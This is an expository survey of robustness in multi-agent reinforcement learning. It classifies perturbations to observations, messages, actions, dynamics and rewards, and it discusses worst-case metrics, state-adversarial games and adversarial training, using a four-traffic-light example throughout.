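# Robustness of multi-agent reinforcement learning to noisy observations, changed dynamics and malicious agents: a taxonomy of perturbations

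## Where a multi-agent system can be disturbed

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent takes an action, the environment changes, and the agent receives a numerical reward based on the result. Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) trains several agents in a shared environment, with a common reward or separate ones. Each agent learns a policy, a rule for choosing an action from what it has observed. Researchers have built such systems for traffic lights, power grids, drone swarms and video games. They usually train the policies in a simulator, where the sensors tend to be exact, the physics stays fixed and every agent follows its policy.

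These conditions do not hold for long outside the simulator. A detector drifts, drivers go faster than the simulated ones did, a controller breaks, or an attacker takes one over. Robustness is the degree to which the policies still work when that happens. The undisturbed training environment is the *nominal model*, and a *perturbation* is any departure from it, whether in observations, dynamics, rewards, actions or messages. The designer of a defence needs to know the cause of a failure, because filtering bad sensor readings will not help with a signal that has jammed on red.

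### One second at four intersections

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (Bukharin, Li and colleagues, 2023) trained four traffic lights on a two-by-two grid. Each road segment is 400 metres long, 700 cars an hour enter on every inflowing lane, and each light picks an action once a second. A light loses reward for queues, waiting time, delays and emergency stops on its incoming lanes, loses a point whenever it changes phase, and gains a point for every car that gets through.

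The state $s_t$ is everything that matters about the grid at time $t$: where each car is, how fast it is going, and what colour each light shows. Each light $i$ receives only a partial observation $o^i_t$, such as the number of cars waiting on its own approaches. These lights decide from their own observations alone, but agents in many other systems communicate, so we suppose that each light also sends its neighbours a message $m^i_t$ with the number of cars it has just released towards them. The policy $\pi^i$ uses the observation and incoming messages to choose an action $a^i_t$ (keep the phase or change it). The signal hardware then carries out an action $\tilde a^i_t$, which equals $a^i_t$ in an undisturbed system. The cars move, the grid passes to a new state $s_{t+1}$, and the lights receive a reward $r_t$.

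The standard model of this loop is the Markov game, also known as a stochastic game, which Zhou, Liu and Tang (2023), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write as

$$\langle N, \mathcal S, \mathcal A^1,\dots,\mathcal A^N, R^1,\dots,R^N, p, \gamma\rangle .$$

There are $N$ agents, a set of states $\mathcal S$, and for each agent a set of actions $\mathcal A^i$ and a reward function $R^i$. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. The transition kernel $p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t, a^1_t,\dots,a^N_t)$ gives the probability of each next state from the current state and the actions of *all* the agents, so the effect of one light turning green depends on what the other three do.

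In that form every agent has access to the full state. The decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, drops this assumption and gives the whole team a single reward. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define it by adding an observation space and an observation function $O$, which governs what the agents receive in each state. One observation rarely pins down the state, so each policy takes the agent's whole history $\tau^i$ of observations and actions as its input, and the team looks for the joint policy that maximises

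$$J(\pi)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\Big].$$

The traffic-light problem combines features of both models. Each light observes only part of the state but has its own reward as well as the global one, so Bukharin et al. call the problem a "partially observable Markov game".

A disturbance can enter at each step of the loop between agent and environment. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) models this for a single agent by placing a "disruptor" $D$ at each point. The environment produces $s_t$ and $r_t$, but the agent receives $\tilde s_t = D_s(s_t)$ and $\tilde r_t = D_r(r_t)$. The agent chooses $a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde s_t)$, and the environment executes $\tilde a_t = D_a(a_t)$. The next state then comes from a transition kernel $P$ that may differ from the training kernel $P^0$. The final score still counts the true rewards $r_t$. In a system with several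 agents, a message can also be lost or altered between sender and receiver, and an agent can stop following its trained policy altogether.

A perturbation that enters at one point usually affects others. If cars drive faster, the detector counts change too, even though the detectors work perfectly. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a robot benchmark, has a useful rule for such cases. It labels a perturbation by where the experimenter intervenes, so a change to the simulated scene counts as environmental even though it alters the camera image.

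Where a disturbance enters also affects how far the damage spreads. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) observe in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* that a false observation at step $t$ changes the future only if it changes the decision at $t$, while a changed transition affects everything after it. A detector that reports nine cars instead of eight does no harm if the light would have stayed green either way. The claim about observations is strictly true only for policies that use just the latest observation, the case Schott's group presents for convenience. A Dec-POMDP policy uses its observation history, so a false reading may change a decision several seconds later.

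### Source, budget, scope, duration and timing

Perturbations that enter a system at the same point can come from very different sources. The source may be random noise, for which Gu and colleagues offer Gaussian and bounded uniform distributions as defaults. It may be a fixed shift, such as a change in a simulated robot's torso length from 0.3 in training to 0.5 in testing. A designer may instead plan for the worst case, the most harmful perturbation within stated limits, whether or not anyone would ever produce it. The source may also be an adaptive attacker, who watches the system run and picks each perturbation in response.

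Perturbations within the same size limit can do different amounts of harm depending on their source, so the limit alone does not fully describe a perturbation. In one experiment, Gu and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot with a standard algorithm, PPO, and falsified the state it received. In one condition, the errors came from a uniform distribution between 0.2 and 0.8. In another, a language model that had a description of the task and access to the current state and reward chose errors within the same range, and performance fell further. Because the experiment covered only one robot and one algorithm, it does not establish how much more harmful chosen errors are than random ones in general.

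Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on MARL by Standen, Kim and Szabo (2023), distinguishes attackers who can inspect the policy network (white-box), attackers who cannot (black-box) and attackers who use no information about the target. Li and colleagues test two kinds of deliberate attack on observations. A greedy attack uses the policy network's gradients to find a damaging error at each step, and a learned attack comes from an adversary trained by reinforcement learning.

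The budget limits the perturbation, and its units vary between papers. For observations, it usually bounds the size of the error $\delta$, so that $\|\delta\|\le\epsilon$. For actions, it often limits how frequently actions are changed or how many agents are affected. Bukharin and colleagues changed the action of a randomly selected traffic light 3% or 5% of the time, and their training method limits the number $K$ of agents whose actions may differ from the intended ones. Gu's group varied the frequency and found that an attack every 100 steps did more harm than one every 500. There is no obvious way to convert an $\epsilon$ on a sensor into a percentage of replaced actions, so it is hard to say that a system is "more robust" to one than to the other.

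Scope is the set of agents that a perturbation reaches. Li and colleagues perturb either all agents with a budget of $\epsilon=0.1$ or a single agent with $\epsilon=0.2$, so a difference between the two conditions could come from scope, budget or both. Scope can also change during an episode. In one setting, *Fault Tolerant Multi-Agent Learning with Adversarial Budget Constraints* (2025) redraws at every step which agent may malfunction and lets at most one fail at a time, so faults can reach every agent over a whole episode.

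A perturbation can last from a single step to the life of the system. *OmniPiano* (2026), a benchmark in which robot hands play the piano, can vary gravity and friction per step or per episode but adds errors to the hands' starting position only at reset. Radio problems tend to last for several time steps, and *Communication-Enhanced Tutoring for Efficient Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) models this by cutting pairs of agents off from each other for several steps in a row. The team's ability to recover after a perturbation ends is a separate property, which Li and colleagues call resilience.

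The remaining distinction is when a disturbance occurs, and the terms for this can mislead. Gu and colleagues call a disturbance "in-training" if it is present in both training and testing, and "post-training" if it appears only in testing. On a simulated running robot, standard algorithms lost performance faster in the post-training condition, as one would expect of policies that had never met the disturbance before. In-training noise of this kind lets a policy practise under the conditions it will face in testing. Falsifying rewards or data also disturbs training, but it calls for different treatment because the attacker wants a policy that is already bad when it goes into operation.

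The table sets one invented case for each entry point against these dimensions. Almost any other combination is possible.

| Entry point | Example at the four lights | Source | Budget | Scope | Duration | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | A dirty detector miscounts waiting cars | Random noise | At most two cars off | One light | Until someone cleans it | Operation |
| Message | An intruder on the radio link inflates the reported number of released cars | Adaptive attacker | One message in ten | One pair of lights | One rush hour | Operation |
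| Executed action | A worn relay ignores some commands to change phase | Random noise | 5% of commands | One light | Permanent | Operation |
| An agent's policy | An intruder runs a different policy on one controller to gridlock the other three | Adaptive attacker | One controller | One light directly, the rest through traffic | Several hours | Operation |
| Transition kernel | Cars travel at whichever speed suits the trained policies least | Worst case | Within 20% of the simulated speed | All lights | Whole episode | Operation |
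| Reward | A software error leaves emergency stops out of the reward | Fixed shift | One term of the reward | All lights | Whole training run | Training |

### Where published taxonomies draw the lines

Schott and colleagues would call the worn relay a problem of dynamics. Their scheme, written for single agents, starts from a function that may alter any component of the environment, then keeps only alterations of the observation and transition functions. They use "perturb" for changes to an element of a single step and "alter" for changes to a component of the model. If something perturbs the action on its way to the environment, the same choice has different effects from the agent's side, so this counts as altering the transition function. Perturbing the current or next state counts as the same kind of alteration.

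Li and colleagues divide perturbations into observation, action and environment, so they would call the relay an action problem. Their 13 test conditions comprise six on observations, six on actions and one on the environment. Bukharin's group instead distinguishes noisy observations, changing transition dynamics and malicious actions of agents. Although "malicious" implies intent, the paper also applies the third category to an agent that merely behaves "differently than expected", so the relay would probably belong there too. This category differs from the others in raising the question of *whose* action went wrong, which has no meaning with one agent.

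Papers on single robots also classify perturbations inconsistently. *The Informational Cost of Agency* (2026) divides perturbations between the agent and the environment, and assigns actuator noise to the agent. Schott's group treats the same noise as a change to the environment. Gu and colleagues keep actions as a separate class but count a change in the robot's own body, such as a longer torso, as environmental. Much of this is a difference in labels, since the same equations can often describe the relay under any of these categories. The categories do influence what gets tested, though. If only one of a benchmark's thirteen conditions changes the environment, its results provide more information about sensors and actuators than about weather.

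Researchers disagree about whether to count reward as a place where a system can be disturbed. Schott and colleagues leave it out, arguing that the reward function serves only for training and a finished policy does not read it. Gu and colleagues include it twice, as an observed reward that may be false and as a reward function that may differ between training and deployment. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of attacks and defences, gives reward its own column beside state, action and model. Standen and colleagues, who cover only attacks during operation, treat reward as something an attacker wants to lower, not as a point of attack. These positions mostly follow from what each group assumes about learning. A false reward signal cannot change the behaviour of a frozen policy, but if the traffic lights keep learning on the street, Schott's reason for the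 exclusion no longer applies.

Most of the schemes leave out messages. For some purposes a received message can be treated as another observation, but its sender may have chosen the content to mislead. Standen and colleagues argue that earlier classifications built on the single-agent decision process could not accommodate such attacks, and they name five "attack vectors" for MARL. The two familiar ones are perturbing observations and perturbing actions. Two more concern communication, where the attacker either intercepts and alters messages between honest agents or joins the exchange and sends misleading messages of its own. In the fifth, which they call natural adversarial examples, the attacker leaves the victims' inputs and outputs alone and acts in the shared environment until the victims face a state they handle badly. For example, a fleet of cars could circle one block to keep a traffic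 light green. Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026), in *Finding the Weakest Link*, later subdivided communication attacks by the choice of victim, message and tempo.

Papers also differ on whether to separate deliberate disturbances from accidental ones. Standen and colleagues define an attack as deliberate manipulation, so their survey excludes accidental faults such as a dirty detector. Bukharin, Gu and Li each cover both accidental noise and deliberate attacks in one framework.

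There is a little evidence that sorting perturbations by entry point is more than a convenience. *AgentPerturb* (2026) tested language-model agents and varied the target of a perturbation (user utterances or procedural specifications, for example) and its type (missing, redundant or incorrect information). Across five models, perturbations with the same target did more similar damage from task to task than perturbations that shared only a type. The result is a correlation and these are not MARL systems, so it is at most a hint that a taxonomy should classify perturbations first by where they enter and then by type.

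### Average return and worst case

"Robust" can refer to two different numbers. Let $J(\pi,u)$ be the return that the joint policy $\pi$ can expect when perturbation $u$ is present, and let $\mathcal U$ be the uncertainty set, the perturbations the policy is meant to withstand. Schott and colleagues give a form general enough to contain both numbers. In slightly simplified notation it is

$$J_{\mathcal R}(\pi)=\min_{\Phi\in\mathcal R}\;\mathbb E_{u\sim\Phi}\big[J(\pi,u)\big],$$

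where $\mathcal R$ is a set of probability distributions over perturbations. If $\mathcal R$ contains one distribution, the minimum has nothing to choose from and the result is an ordinary average over perturbations. If $\mathcal R$ contains every distribution on $\mathcal U$, the minimum puts all the weight on the most harmful perturbation, and the result is the worst-case value $\min_{u\in\mathcal U}J(\pi,u)$. The worst-case value can never exceed the average.

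Average and worst-case scores can rank policies in opposite orders. Suppose detectors are noisy on 95% of days and one of them is dead on the other 5%. Controller A scores −80 on noisy days and −300 with a dead detector, while controller B scores −100 and −120. A has the better average, −91 against −101, but B has the better worst case, −120 against −300. A city that counts total delay over the year should buy A, and one that worries about ambulances might prefer B. Conditional value at risk, the mean over a chosen worst fraction of cases, is one of several measures between the two. Over the worst tenth of days, A gets −190 and B gets −110.

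An average over perturbations depends on the distribution chosen for them. In *LIBERO-MOR*, each group of perturbations contributes in proportion to its number of types. Of the 22 types, 10 concern vision and two concern the environment, so the overall figure largely reflects the vision perturbations. A longer list would not remove the problem, because the space of possible perturbations in continuous control is "effectively unbounded" (*The Informational Cost of Agency*).

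The worst case is hard to find. The return under a successful attack is only an upper bound on the worst-case value, since a stronger attack may lower the return further. A lower bound requires a proof, which Bukharin et al. give for policies that respond smoothly to small observation errors. The worst-case value also depends on the size of the uncertainty set. Schott et al. warn that if the set is extremely large, the policy has to do equally well in any conceivable environment and ends up choosing its actions uniformly at random.

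Papers sometimes switch between average and worst-case scores. Li and colleagues define robustness as an expectation over perturbations, but for the environment condition they draw 50 rollouts (complete runs) from a range of physical settings and report the worst one. This score is neither an average nor the true worst case, because the draw may have missed a harsher setting. If each setting gets a single run, bad luck in that run can also lower the score. Their environment and noise scores therefore need to be interpreted separately.

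### Partial views and unfamiliar teammates

If a traffic light can observe only its own approaches, that limit is part of the observation function $O$ of the nominal model, and the policy is learned with it in place. A perturbation replaces $O$ with something else. The same physical defect can therefore be nominal or a perturbation, depending on the simulator used for training. Jitter in the car counts is nominal if the simulator included it with the right distribution, and a policy with a memory can then learn to average it out. If the simulator had perfect counts, the same jitter is a perturbation. An attacker's false readings are even worse for such a policy, because they follow no fixed distribution that it could have learned in training.

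New teammates are harder to classify. Suppose the city replaces one of the four controllers with a competent product from another company, which holds green longer and releases cars in larger batches. For the other three controllers, this is formally the same as a takeover, because a different policy now controls the fourth light. But the new controller has the same reward as the others, so a team that treats it as an adversary loses the chance to cooperate with it. *Adaptability in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Hady and colleagues, 2025) separates robustness, which mostly concerns noise and perturbations, from adaptability, which covers coping with unfamiliar partners, changing team sizes and new tasks.

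That distinction is not always clear in experiments. Bukharin and colleagues also tested their trained traffic lights on a four-by-four grid, using four copies of the original team, one for each two-by-two block. They count this as a changed environment, but for a light at the edge of its block, control of the next junction has also changed, even though no agent there is faulty or hostile.

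## Noisy and falsified observations

A false observation does harm only by changing the agent's action, because it does not alter the environment itself. If eight cars are waiting at a traffic light and the detector reports five, the controller is still penalized for eight, and the next state still depends on the real queue.

A team can fail in a way that a single agent cannot, because its members can receive different false observations. In *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?*, Han, Su and colleagues (2022) describe agents that have to spread out over landmarks. When their observations are falsified, the agents head the wrong way and leave one landmark uncovered, although each agent's move may be sensible given what it observed.

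### From random noise to trained attackers

The simplest disturbance is random noise. In *Robustness to Multi-Modal Environment Uncertainty in MARL using Curriculum Learning*, Agrawal, Aralikatti and colleagues (2023) draw the reported state from a normal distribution centred on the true state and truncated at two standard deviations, which limits the error in any single report. An attacker can produce such noise without knowing anything about the agents, but the attack is inefficient because many of the errors change no decision.

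A gradient-based attack picks the error on purpose, one time step at a time. Let $a$ be the action that agent $i$ would choose on the true observation $o$, and let $\ell$ be a loss that grows as the policy moves probability away from $a$. The basic version of the attack reports

$$\tilde o = o+\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_o\,\ell(\pi^i(\cdot\mid o),a)\big),$$

which shifts every number in the observation by the full budget $\epsilon$, in whichever direction does most to unsettle the choice. The attacker needs the weights of the policy network, or a good enough copy of it, and the observation it is about to falsify. It does not need to know the reward or the dynamics, and that is also its weakness. Making a light change phase a second early may cost nothing, while a lie repeated for a minute at the right junction can back traffic up into the next one. The formula has no way of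 telling these apart.

An attacker trained by reinforcement learning can learn the most damaging way to falsify a team's observations. Han and colleagues note that if the agents' policies are fixed, the attacker faces an ordinary single-agent learning problem. Its state is the true state, its actions are the observations it reports to the agents, and its reward is the negative of the team's reward. With finitely many states and actions, such a problem always has an optimal policy, so a most damaging attack exists for any fixed team. To learn it, the attacker needs the true state, the reward, and many practice episodes against the team or a simulation of it, but it doesn't need the agents' network weights.

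Han's group tested both random noise and a trained attacker on MADDPG, a standard algorithm whose agents act separately but train with a shared view of the whole environment. In cooperative navigation, the landmark task, the mean reward per episode was −389 without disturbance, −488 with noise and −538 with the attacker. In physical deception, where two agents must hide the true target from an opponent, the corresponding rewards were 3.03, 1.24 and −0.95. Both disturbances were limited to 1.0 on each coordinate, but the noise clusters around zero, while the attacker can always use the full limit. Part of the difference between them is therefore due to the size of the errors and not to how well the attacker chose them.

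### The state-adversarial Markov game

Han and colleagues build this kind of attacker into the model and call the result a state-adversarial Markov game. The agents share one reward. In true state $s$, agent $i$ receives a report $\rho^i$ from its own adversary, which must choose it from a set of admissible perturbed states $\mathcal P^i_s$. This set is the adversary's budget. If a detector can be off by at most two cars and the true count is eight, the set would contain every state with a count from six to ten. The set always includes the true state, so an adversary may also report the true state.

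The adversary's policy $\chi^i(\cdot\mid s)$ is a probability distribution over the admissible reports. The agent then acts by $\pi^i(\cdot\mid\rho^i)$. Writing $\pi$ and $\chi$ for the joint policies of the agents and the adversaries, the value of a starting state is

$$V_{\pi,\chi}(s)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;s_0=s,\ \rho_t\sim\chi(\cdot\mid s_t),\ a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\rho_t)\Big],$$

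and its worst-case value is $\bar V_\pi(s)=\min_\chi V_{\pi,\chi}(s)$.

The model makes three simplifications that matter later. Each report describes a whole state of the environment, so an agent without an adversary would see the true state in full. The agents have no memory and react only to the latest report. Each adversary falsifies one agent's reports, but they all share the same goal and in the worst case act as a single adversary. If the adversaries' policy were fixed, the game would be an ordinary Dec-POMDP. The difficulty comes from the minimum over the adversaries' policies, since the worst-case policy changes whenever the agents change theirs.

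### No policy is best from every starting state

In an undisturbed problem with a shared reward, some joint policy is at least as good as every other from every starting state, because the team can pick its best joint action in each state separately. Han and colleagues call the equivalent under perturbed observations a state-robust totally optimal policy, which is a policy $\pi^*$ with $\bar V_{\pi^*}(s)\ge\bar V_\pi(s)$ for all $\pi$ and all $s$. They use a game with two agents, two states and two actions to prove that such a policy may not exist.

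| True state | Both agents choose the same action | The agents choose different actions |
|---|---|---|
| $s_1$ | Reward 1, move to $s_2$ | Reward 0, stay in $s_1$ |
| $s_2$ | Reward 0, move to $s_1$ | Reward 1, stay in $s_2$ |

The discount factor is 0.99, so a reward of 1 at every step is worth 100 in total. Either adversary may report either state.

When the reported states are accurate, the agents should choose the same action in $s_1$ and different actions in $s_2$, which earns 100 from either state. If adversaries swap the two states in their reports, agents following this policy act wrongly every time, and the value falls to 0.

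The agents can protect themselves by ignoring the reports. If they always choose different actions, they earn 100 when starting from $s_2$ and 0 from $s_1$, where they remain. If each chooses its action by a fair coin toss at every step, they earn 50 from either state. If they always choose the same action, they alternate between the two states and earn 50.25 from $s_1$ and 49.75 from $s_2$.

A totally optimal policy would have to equal the best of these from each state, so it would need 100 from $s_2$ and at least 50.25 from $s_1$. To get 100 from $s_2$, the agents must choose different actions with certainty even if the adversaries tell them both that they are in $s_1$. But then they also choose different actions when they are in $s_1$ and the adversaries tell the truth, which earns them nothing. No policy can therefore meet both requirements.

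### Nash equilibria

A Nash equilibrium asks for less. The agents' policies only need to be such that nobody gains by changing policy alone, and two agents can be stuck in a poor arrangement that neither can improve without the other. Han and colleagues define a robust total Nash equilibrium as a pair $(\pi^*,\chi^*)$ that satisfies

$$V_{(\pi^i,\pi^{-i*}),\,\chi^*}(s)\;\le\;V_{\pi^*,\chi^*}(s)\;\le\;V_{\pi^*,\,(\chi^i,\chi^{-i*})}(s)$$

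for every state $s$, every agent $i$ and every alternative $\pi^i$ and $\chi^i$, where $-i$ stands for everyone except $i$. In words, no agent can raise the value by changing only its own policy, and no adversary can lower it by changing only its own lies, whatever the starting state.

In ordinary Markov games, one can find an equilibrium for each state separately and combine them. The single-state equilibria also exist in this model, but they cannot always be combined, because the agent does not know which state it is in. When it observes $s_1$, it must follow the same policy whether the true state is $s_1$ or any other state in which an adversary may report $s_1$.

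To show that an equilibrium may not exist, Han and colleagues change only the transitions from $s_1$ in the two-state game in their appendix. Matching in $s_1$ now keeps the agents there, and differing sends them to $s_2$. The agents can earn 100 from $s_1$ by always matching, and from $s_2$ by always differing. Han and colleagues conclude that no policy can be an equilibrium for both states, because an equilibrium for $s_1$ requires the agents to match with certainty and one for $s_2$ requires them to differ with certainty.

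This step is wrong. Suppose both agents toss a fair coin regardless of what they hear. If one of them deviates, the other's coin still makes the actions match half the time, so the deviation gains nothing. The adversaries can't do any harm either, because the agents ignore them. Both states are worth 50 and both inequalities hold as equalities, so this is an equilibrium under the paper's definition, although a bad one.

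The theorem itself survives with a different example. Go back to the game in the table, let agent 1 alone choose between "match" and "differ", and give agent 2 actions that have no effect. If $(\pi^*,\chi^*)$ were an equilibrium, then for any other policy $\pi$ of agent 1

$$\bar V_\pi(s)\le V_{\pi,\chi^*}(s)\le V_{\pi^*,\chi^*}(s)=\bar V_{\pi^*}(s)$$

from every state, which makes $\pi^*$ totally optimal. The argument about the table rules that out, and so there is no equilibrium. Han and colleagues go on to suggest that an equilibrium is missing whenever the single-state equilibria have different requirements, which would make non-existence common. The coin-tossing agents are a reason to doubt this. How often equilibria are missing in games where every agent matters remains open.

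*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Uncertainty* (He, Han and colleagues, 2023), written by largely the same researchers, reaches a positive result. As Han and colleagues describe it, a Nash equilibrium exists if the adversaries' policies are bijective mappings, which means that an adversary never uses the same report for two different states. The adversaries in Han's paper can do this, for example by always reporting $s_1$, and this difference separates the two results. Agrawal and colleagues, however, credit Han's paper with *finding* a Nash equilibrium under state uncertainty, which is close to the opposite of its theorem.

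A bijective lie destroys no information, so agents who knew the mapping could recover the true state from the report. Many real disturbances do destroy information. A detector that counts no higher than ten cars gives the same reading for ten and for fifteen. Random noise is not a bijection either, because it can produce different reports for the same state. Restricting lies to bijections also does not restore the totally optimal policy, because the argument about the table used only two mappings, always telling the truth and always swapping the two states, and both are bijections.

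### Weighting the starting states

If no policy is best from every state, the designer has to decide how much each state counts. Han and colleagues use the probability $\Pr(s_0)$ that an episode starts there, and define a robust agent policy as one that maximizes the worst-case expected state value:

$$\pi^*\in\arg\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_{s_0\sim\Pr(s_0)}\big[\bar V_\pi(s_0)\big].$$

They prove that such a policy exists in every state-adversarial game with finitely many states and actions. The value depends continuously on the probabilities in $\pi$ and $\chi$, because discounting makes distant rewards too small to cause a jump. The minimum of this value over the adversaries is also continuous, so it reaches a maximum on the set of policies, which is closed and bounded. The proof does not show how to find the policy.

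The game in the table shows how much the starting probabilities can matter. Suppose both adversaries always report $s_1$, and imagine two copies of the game, one starting in each state, with the same sequence of actions. Matching actions switch the state of both copies, and differing actions leave both states unchanged. The copies are therefore always in opposite states and exactly one earns a reward at each step, so their values add up to 100. No policy can guarantee more than 100 in total across the two starting states, and the team can only choose how to divide that total between them.

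Let $w$ be the probability of starting in $s_2$. If $w=0.49$, the robust policy is always matching, with an expected value just over 50, against 49 for always differing. If $w=0.51$, the robust policy is always differing, with an expected value of 51, against just under 50 for always matching. This shift of two percentage points lowers the guarantee when starting in $s_1$ from 50.25 to 0. A designer who finds that unacceptable should not use the starting distribution as the weights, because it reflects how often an episode starts in a state and has little to do with how bad a failure there would be.

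The existence result also depends on the shared reward. If each agent has its own reward and its own adversary, the adversaries may disagree about which false observation is worst, and Han and colleagues note that the worst-case expected value is then not well defined. The result therefore does not cover a city where each traffic light is rewarded for the traffic at its own junction.

### What memory changes

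All these results are for agents that act only on the latest report. Han and colleagues chose this restriction to keep the computation manageable. They also suspected that memory might not help, because an adversary that reports at random, or always reports $s_1$, gives the agents no information, however many reports they remember.

Their own game suggests otherwise if the agents know where they start. From $s_1$ they can match once, which earns 1 and takes them to $s_2$, and then differ at every later step. This strategy is worth 100, and the adversaries cannot lower that value because the agents ignore all reports. Each agent only has to remember whether it has already moved. Without memory, the best guarantee is 50.25. But if the team is equally likely to start in either state, memory doesn't help, because the two copies still share a total of 100.

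Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026), in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, formally study memory in a model with one agent and one adversary. Zhang, Chen and colleagues introduced that model in 2020 and showed that sometimes no memoryless policy is best from every state. They left open whether a policy that uses its whole history could be.

Kaplowitz's group proves that it need not be either. In their example, state $s_3$ gives a reward of 1 per step for as long as the agent plays $a_1$, and state $s_1$ gives no reward until the agent plays $a_2$. The adversary may report $s_1$ when the true state is $s_3$. To get any reward from $s_1$, the agent must at some point play $a_2$ after an unbroken run of true "$s_1$" reports. In $s_3$, the adversary can fake the same run and trick the agent into leaving the rewarding state, so a longer record of observations does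 not help the agent.

Kaplowitz and colleagues show that an equilibrium always exists if the starting distribution is fixed and both sides can use everything they have seen and done. The agent policies that belong to an equilibrium are then exactly those that maximize the worst-case value, whereas these two goals differ in Han's model. For a game of limited length, the proof lists every complete plan each side could follow and applies von Neumann's minimax theorem to random choices among them. It then lets the length grow and uses discounting to show that the effect of later steps on the value shrinks to zero.

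The proof assumes perfect recall, meaning that each player remembers all its own observations and actions. A team treated as a single player lacks perfect recall if its members see different reports and cannot pool them. The result therefore does not apply directly to Han's setting. An obvious next question is whether a similar result holds for teams.

Memory can hurt the agent as well as help it, because the adversary gets it too. In a small game that Kaplowitz and colleagues solve by hand, the agent makes an opening move, chance picks one of three states, the adversary reports either the true state or one particular neighbouring state, and the agent makes a final move. The game is worth 0.25 to the agent if both sides are memoryless and 0 if both have memory. An adversary with memory can lie differently after each opening move, whereas a memoryless one must use the same strategy after both.

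In a version of the Atari game *Freeway*, the agent did better with memory:

| Condition in *Freeway* | Value to the agent |
|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.857 |
| Adversary, both sides with memory | 0.817 |
| Adversary, both sides memoryless (approximate) | 0.759 |

Giving the agent memory recovered a bit more than half of the performance lost to the adversary. However, the adversary had no effect from the game's default start, because the game lasted twelve decisions and the agent found a fixed sequence of moves that needed no observations. The experimenters then searched for two starting screens similar enough for the adversary to pass one off as the other, and started the agent in either with equal probability.

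Kaplowitz's method of computing these values splits each step in two, so that the adversary first picks a report and the agent then picks an action. It passes the resulting game to an existing solver for games in which one side sees everything. The solver narrows the gap between a lower and an upper bound on the value until it falls below a chosen $\epsilon$, which gives a proven guarantee for the policies it returns. Computing time grows by a factor of roughly 20 to 30 with every two additional steps, and a random game of ten steps with 3.1 million states took 2,200 seconds and 8.6 gigabytes of memory. The method is therefore far from able to handle four traffic lights deciding once a second for an hour.

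### Training against an adversary

For larger problems, researchers give up the guarantee and train the agents with an opponent that lies to them. (The smooth policies of Bukharin and colleagues, with their provable bound, are an exception.) Han's group calls its version RMA3C, for Robust Multi-Agent Adversarial Actor-Critic. An actor is a network that chooses actions, and a critic is a network that estimates the return to expect from them. Each agent has an actor $\pi^i$ and an adversary $\chi^i$, and a central critic sees the true state and all the actions. Training repeats the following steps:

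1. Each adversary reads the true state and proposes an error. The algorithm clips it so that no coordinate of the report is more than $d$ away from the truth.
2. Each actor chooses an action from its falsified report.
3. The environment carries out the joint action from the true state, and the algorithm stores the true state, the actions, the reward and the next state.
4. The critic learns from the stored data to predict returns more accurately.
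5. The actors' weights move in the direction that raises the predicted return, and the adversaries' weights in the direction that lowers it.

In operation, only the actors remain.

Han and colleagues acknowledge that the last step, gradient descent ascent, does not always converge on problems like this one. Their existence theorem also assumes finitely many states, while the test tasks involve positions in a continuous plane. There is no proof that RMA3C finds the robust agent policy or comes close. In the experiments, the adversaries learned at a tenth of the actors' rate, so the actors may at times have been training against an opponent that lagged behind them.

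The comparison covers MADDPG, M3DDPG and MAPPO. M3DDPG trains each agent as if all the others were working against it, which prepares it for bad actions but not for bad observations. MAPPO is a multi-agent version of PPO with no protection against either. Han's group also trained these baselines with either random noise or the adversaries saved from a finished RMA3C run. The scores are mean rewards over 2,000 test episodes, averaged over ten runs. In the exchange target task, two agents must each reach a landmark revealed only to the other agent.

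| Algorithm | Navigation, noise | Navigation, trained adversary | Exchange target, noise | Exchange target, trained adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | −487.67 | −537.56 | −55.79 | −71.65 |
| M3DDPG | −478.96 | −515.85 | −54.40 | −70.68 |
| MAPPO | −523.83 | −572.39 | −86.51 | −109.26 |
| RMA3C | −390.20 | −400.82 | −46.23 | −50.23 |

RMA3C had the best score in every column and also did best in the two tasks with an opponent. Its navigation score under noise was almost the same as MADDPG's without any disturbance (−388.59). Of the three baselines, MAPPO scored best on both tasks without disturbance and worst when the reports were false, so ordinary benchmark results would have been a poor guide to choosing among them.

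Han and colleagues highlight improvements of "up to" 46.56% with noise and 54.02% with the trained adversary. Both figures come from the exchange target task and compare RMA3C with MAPPO, the weakest baseline on that task. Against the best baseline on the same task, the gains are about 15% and 29%. In navigation they are about 19% and 22%. With six agents instead of three, RMA3C scored −3,079 against the trained adversary and MAPPO −3,122, a difference of 1.4%. These percentages are an unreliable measure, because adding a constant to every reward would change them without changing any agent's behaviour. Still, the small gain with six agents is a reason not to assume that the method scales to large teams.

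Another weakness of the test against the trained adversary is that RMA3C's agents had already trained with these adversaries. A real attacker would study the finished policies and train a new attack against them, which Han and colleagues did not test. Their scores show that RMA3C withstands falsified observations from the adversaries it trained with, and random noise of the same maximum size. They also report RMA3C's results only with disturbed observations, so the tests do not show how much performance it gives up for robustness when the sensors work.

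Agents trained against one particular adversary may overfit to its behaviour. Zhou et al. (2025), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Adversary*, use an adversary whose choices are partly random. Their method, ATSA, splits the adversary into two components. SDor selects a change in the agents' behaviour to hurt the team, and STor searches for observation errors that would cause this change. A loss function measures the gap between the change SDor selected and the change the false observations actually caused in the agents' policy.

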